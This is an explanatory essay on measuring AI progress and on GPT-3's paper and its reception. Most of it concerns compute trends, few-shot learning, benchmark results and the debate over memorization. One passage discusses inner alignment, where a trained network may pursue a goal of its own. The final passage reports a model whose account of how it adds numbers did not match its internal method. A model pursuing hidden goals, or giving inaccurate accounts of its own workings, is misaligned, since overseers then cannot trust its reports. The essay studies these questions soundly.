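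The 44-fold figure is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets the size of training steps, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of the later networks by a factor of two to four.

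A more basic objection, which Hernandez and Brown accept, is that one image benchmark cannot measure algorithmic progress in general. They had few data points, all from tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which everyone agreed AI had improved a lot. Their sample therefore has much the same bias as AI Impacts' collection of jumps. They thought the gains might be much smaller on other tasks, such as certain reasoning tasks.

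They nevertheless believed that 44 was more likely to be too low than too high, because the method counts only improvements made after someone first achieves a result. It therefore excludes AlexNet's own contribution, although matching AlexNet with the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. This is a good reason to think that the study misses something important, but it doesn't show how much. The method also leaves out the resources used in development, including those for automated searches for better network designs, which EfficientNet's developers credited for much of its performance.

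### Hernandez's case for measurement

Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that people talk past each other about AI, because some discuss what it can do now and regard speculation as unscientific, while others discuss what it might do later. He wanted to give both groups some measurements to argue from. He thought extending a measured curve, with some idea of what might stop it, was one of the more reliable ways to forecast, and easier for outsiders to accept than a panel of expert forecasters. He also recommended deciding in advance what five years of slow or fast progress would look like. But he called AI progress one of the fuzziest things he had ever tried to measure, far less clear-cut than a company's revenue and costs.

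In his best-known measurement, Hernandez and Dario Amodei found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. From the 1960s until 2012, it had roughly followed Moore's law, doubling every two years. Hernandez credited AlexNet with the change, though it had hardly registered as a jump in accuracy. AlexNet showed that neural networks could be worth money, and companies could move existing chips to AI much faster than universities could train new researchers.

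The growth slightly raised his expectations for AI, but he agreed that progress would slow if compute had been driving it and the growth stopped. He was more confident that governments should provide academics with large amounts of compute, because academics were losing the ability to check the work of industrial laboratories.

Hernandez also combined the two trends. If the largest experiments used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and each unit of compute could do 25 times as much, their "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. The paper calls this estimate more speculative than the rest. The estimate applies a gain measured on image recognition to the largest systems of 2018, many of which played games or processed language.

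He also saw merit in the opposing view that researchers may be measuring progress on the problems where progress is easy. His example was sample efficiency, the amount of experience a system needs to learn something. Game-playing systems often needed the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes of practice, which rules out the same approach where data are scarce.

The growth in compute did slow. Hernandez described the trend as tenfold growth a year, and *On AI and Compute* gives it as a doubling every 3.5 months. HumanProgress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* gives a slower rate since about 2010, though for a wider set of systems. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet had 11 years earlier. Tenfold growth every year would have made it 100 billion times as much.

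### Later estimates of algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* studied ImageNet again, this time by fitting a statistical model to about a hundred vision systems to separate the contributions of algorithms, compute and data. It found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months is within that range. A 2024 study of language models found that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months.

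In *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech questioned what such rates mean. Most of the innovations they tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every scale. Together these gains came to less than 10-fold, and less than a tenth of the total improvement extrapolated to 2025. Most of the total came from innovations whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose a new network design needs half as much compute as the old one in small training runs, but only a tenth as much in very large ones. If a company adopts the design and spends more on training each year, its efficiency gain will rise from 2-fold to 10-fold without any further innovations.

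If that is right, no single rate of algorithmic progress applies to everyone. A researcher training small models would gain much less than the eight-month figure suggests, and a slowdown in compute would slow that progress too. AlexNet-level accuracy is a modest target by later standards, so Hernandez and Brown's method would largely miss gains that appear only in very large training runs.

In estimates from December 2025, "catch-up" progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match a recent leading model falls once that model exists, was much faster. Developers who are catching up can use better training data, including text written by stronger models, whereas Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs. Catch-up rates therefore better indicate how soon competitors can reproduce a new ability than how soon the leading laboratories will produce the next one.

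## GPT-3: what the paper showed and how its first readers took it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion, and the largest comparable model until then had 17 billion. Hernandez and Brown had measured how little compute it takes to reach a fixed result, while Brown, Mann and colleagues tested how far results improve when a developer keeps nearly the same design and uses far more compute.

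A language model like GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write longer text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this for each new token. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged. They trained eight versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. About 60% of the text came from a filtered crawl of the web, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia.

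OpenAI had reason to expect a larger model to perform better. In January, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its parameters, training data and compute. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the loss by the same percentage, here only a few percent. If doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, the 117-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3, nearly seven doublings, would cut it by about 30%.

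Larger models also learned more from each piece of text, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to increase model size. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their formula says that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. After reading this work, Nicholas had written in an earlier issue of the Alignment Newsletter that he was very optimistic about language models, but wary of drawing conclusions about general intelligence or even other branches of AI.

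GPT-3 extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude of compute. The loss stayed close to the predicted line, though Brown and colleagues thought there might be a slight bend.

### How a few-shot prompt works

Fine-tuning was the usual way to get a language model to do a particular job. Researchers collect thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples and train the model further on them, which changes its parameters and produces a specialized copy. In few-shot learning, they leave the parameters unchanged and put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

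One of the paper's prompts defines a "whatpu", an invented small furry animal, and gives a human-written sentence about seeing some very cute whatpus in Africa. It then defines doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and ends where the second example sentence should come. The pattern is a definition followed by a sentence, so a good predictor should continue with a sentence about farduddles. GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

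Brown and colleagues left this answer in the prompt and went on to the next invented word. For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 supplied a past tense, "screeghed". The network itself did not change during the exercise, so the meaning of "farduddle" was available to it only from the prompt.

A prompt with one example is "one-shot", and a prompt with only an instruction is "zero-shot". GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples. The researchers called the underlying ability meta-learning. Web pages contain many quizzes, word lists and other repeated patterns, and a model that detects the pattern partway down a page will predict the rest better. Training to predict text may therefore teach a network to pick up tasks from context without anyone having designed it to do so.

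### Where GPT-3 did well and where it trailed

Readers paid particular attention to the arithmetic results. With 50 solved problems in the prompt, the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got less than 20% of two-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got just over half, and the largest got all of them. GPT-3 scored 80% on three-digit addition and 94% on three-digit subtraction, but only about 25% with four digits and 10% with five.

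GPT-3 also did well on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It scored 65.2% with several examples, 59.1% with one and 53.7% with none. College applicants averaged 57%, and guessing would give 20%.

On standard benchmarks the results were far less even:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 68.0 |
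| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA | Answer questions in a conversation about a text | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from web searches | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE, high school | Reading comprehension from English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | Reading questions that need counting or arithmetic | 36.5 | 89.1 |
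| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |

All the systems in the last column except LAMBADA's had been fine-tuned for the task. On WiC, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and rewording the prompt several times did not help. Brown and colleagues noticed that it was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. They suspected that a model that reads only from left to right is badly suited to tasks that require looking back. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 did beat a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model. GPT-3 used 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large had trained on 125,000 in all.

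Some of the test questions were also in the training text. The researchers had tried to remove them, but a bug left many in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that showed no overlap with that text. Most scores hardly changed, and they flagged the two benchmarks where memorization might have helped.

### Shah's draft

Shah posted a draft of his summary for issue #102 as a comment on LessWrong. He explained the paper's main hypothesis as saying that text is so diverse that predicting it well already requires adapting to the input, so a good enough predictor will be a meta-learner. Few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores. Shah took this as suggestive evidence that larger models have more incentive to learn "general reasoning abilities", an inference the researchers had not stated outright.

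His opinion was strongly favorable. He wrote that he had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary gradient descent on a sufficiently varied set of tasks could produce general reasoning, and he called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of this. He was puzzled that GPT-3 needed so many examples to identify a task, since nobody should need 50 worked additions to see that the task is addition.

With one example, GPT-3 got 99.6% of two-digit additions right. But on three-digit addition, its score rose from 65.5% with one example to 80.2% with 50. The extra examples must therefore do more than identify the task, though the paper doesn't establish what else they do.

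Shah then turned to inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained network pursues the goal it was trained on or another one that it learned. The day after the GPT-3 paper, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared the proposals partly by how well each would deal with this problem, and complained that earlier work had neglected it. The worry assumes that training can produce a network that itself searches for the options that best serve some goal. Shah thought GPT-3 gave this assumption limited support, as evidence that networks learn to "reason generally" but not that they learn to search in pursuit of an objective of their own. This distinction seems right, because a model can add numbers and complete analogies without having an objective of its own.

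### What a forgotten carry shows

Brown and colleagues offered two reasons for thinking that GPT-3 calculates rather than recalls memorized answers. They searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. Wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, suggesting errors in an actual calculation.

One reader on LessWrong pointed out that a forgotten carry could equally indicate memorization. A model that had memorized the sums of single digits and applied them column by column would make this mistake, giving 114 for 48 + 76 instead of 124. Another reader answered that GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit sum right, so it must usually carry correctly.

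A short calculation supports the reply. Two random digits add up to less than ten 55% of the time. A model that never carried would therefore get 55% of two-digit additions right and about 30% of three-digit ones, while GPT-3 got 100% and 80%. The 13-billion-parameter model's two-digit score is close to 55%, which may be a coincidence.

The search is weaker evidence than it looks. It covered only two ways of writing an addition, with a plus sign or with the word "plus". One reader observed that it would miss a sentence about a 350-calorie breakfast with 200 calories from one food and 150 from another. It also left out two-digit problems, and there are only 10,000 of those, few enough for a very large network to memorize. The three-digit results are better evidence of calculation, because the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers to all million possible additions. They don't show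 what kind of procedure it uses.

### A disappointing paper?

The best-known sceptical reading was "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" by nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had used GPT-2 extensively and admired it. He called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". He argued that GPT-2 had shown that much larger models could do surprising things when few people knew this, but that by 2020 everyone knew and several groups were building such models. He also thought Brown and colleagues cared too much about benchmark scores and too little about learning from examples. On their plot for SuperGLUE, the first example helped but later ones added little.

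The experiment with invented words impressed him most, because developmental linguists give similar tests to children and earlier language models had struggled with them. Yet GPT-3 had written only five sentences using invented words, and nobody had scored them, while dozens of less interesting tasks had full statistics.

Like Shah, he asked what a fiftieth example of addition could teach the model that the first forty-nine had not, but he drew the opposite conclusion. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text, it should hardly need examples, and the test is poor evidence about few-shot learning. If it had learned to reason about arbitrary symbols, the examples would matter, but he doubted this because it would be an astonishing ability in a language model. He proposed testing GPT-3 on "fake arithmetic", in which familiar signs have new meanings. This would have distinguished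 between the two explanations far better than the paper's tests did.

Critics elsewhere objected to the word "learner". One suggested a more careful title, saying that models learn many tasks during training, which users can then call up by example. A LessWrong reader replied that this was much the same claim, but it is weaker, because calling up a known skill is different from acquiring a new one. Brown and colleagues conceded that they couldn't tell which was happening. They thought GPT-3 must have learned translation during training, but was more likely to have learned to unscramble words from the examples. When they inserted random punctuation between a word's letters, GPT-3 recovered the word 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. That looks like learning, although the examples may also have clarified an odd instruction.

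The replies to nostalgebraist were mostly about what would happen next. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that the GPT-2 results had implied a prediction about larger models, and that OpenAI had now confirmed it. One reader went from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up, and from about 20% to 30% that some sort of transformative AI was within five years.

A user called dxu argued that on several tasks, scores had stayed flat across the smaller models and then jumped at the largest size, so a flat curve did not prove there was a limit. nostalgebraist thought those jumps looked like noise. He expected fine-tuning to remain the better choice in practice, and cited WiC as one of the tasks where few-shot learning had leveled off well below fine-tuned performance. According to a later reply, Matt Brockman had closed half of the gap on WiC by writing better prompts, with no fine-tuning.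 At least some of GPT-3's low scores therefore reflected the researchers' prompts as well as the model.

### Branwen's case for scaling

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the opposite case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 that he has revised several times since. The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from simple networks and simple learning rules applied to varied experience on an enormous scale. Branwen was struck by how crude GPT-3 was. It used a design from 2018 and was trained only on text, only to predict the next token, yet its loss was still falling at the predicted rate. He had expected the curve to flatten by about 100 billion parameters.

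He put the training cost at around $5 million, and thought models with trillions of parameters were possible for $10 million to $100 million. He also proposed a mechanism for meta-learning. Memorizing is easiest for a network, and a table of tens of thousands of sums may take up no more room in it than a general method for addition. But text from the whole internet contains far too many sums for a table. With enough data, the general method becomes the most compact way to predict them all, and training favors it. In his view, the same pressure applied to many kinds of task at once produces meta-learning.

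This would explain why the ability to do arithmetic might appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, but it was a conjecture, since Branwen had not looked inside the network. The scaling laws predict only the loss, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how to tell from the loss which abilities would appear, or when.

On LessWrong, one reader thought GPT-3 was more like a broad, flexible service than a step toward general intelligence. It would do what people asked, but would not come up with things to do. Another suggested connecting it to a reinforcement-learning agent, for example by training it on the player-written guide to the computer game NetHack and passing what it had learned to a program that plays the game. In his essay, Branwen similarly calls GPT-3 an "idiot savant" of text and expects such models to supply other systems with knowledge of the world.

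### Misuse

Brown and colleagues listed misinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent student essays among the activities that better text generation could make easier. As evidence, they had about 80 Americans per model judge whether a person or a machine had written short news articles. Readers were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time about GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 12% correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written. The researchers called this a "concerning milestone".

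They nevertheless judged that less skilled groups were not an immediate danger. They had been watching forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. Members had talked a good deal about misusing GPT-2 after its release in 2019, mostly when it was in the news, but the researchers found few experiments and no successful use. Professional threat analysts reported no change in the operations of well-resourced groups such as state hackers. One obstacle was reliability, because someone still has to check every post if a disinformation bot writes nonsense 1% of the time.

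This was reasonable evidence about GPT-2, which people could download. It was weaker evidence about GPT-3, which nobody outside OpenAI had yet been able to misuse. The researchers also expected later models to be reliable enough to attract more interest.

### How the readings have held up

The case for scaling has held up better than the case against it. Participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that few-shot learning had come merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue. It has, and in late 2026 the most capable general AI systems are still built around large language models, with abilities far beyond GPT-3's.

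Language models now work as agents on long tasks because developers added to text prediction, using training on human judgments, reinforcement learning and images. Brown and colleagues had recommended all three in 2020 because they expected pure text prediction to reach its limits. Developers also changed how they scaled models. DeepMind researchers concluded in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, which meant that GPT-3 was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. GPT-3 could therefore be a service in 2020 and still be a step toward something more general.

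In a later review of his own post, Nostalgebraist withdrew his complaint about the name and his remark that the paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable. He had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts for practical work, so OpenAI's release of a commercial service built on them surprised him. He stood by his criticism of the term "meta-learning", which he thought had caused a lot of confusion.

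That criticism got some support in 2021 from *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which Shah highlighted in issue #152. Perez and colleagues argued that researchers often use many additional labeled examples to choose their prompts, and so overstate what a model can do with only a few. Brown and colleagues had themselves used separate data, where they had it, to choose how many examples to include.

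On arithmetic, both sides of the argument about the forgotten carry were partly right. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from something like a memorized table of single-digit sums. The model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, its answer described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. GPT-3 was a much older model and may have used another method, but the finding shows that a language model can rely on memorized pieces and still calculate sums it has never seen.
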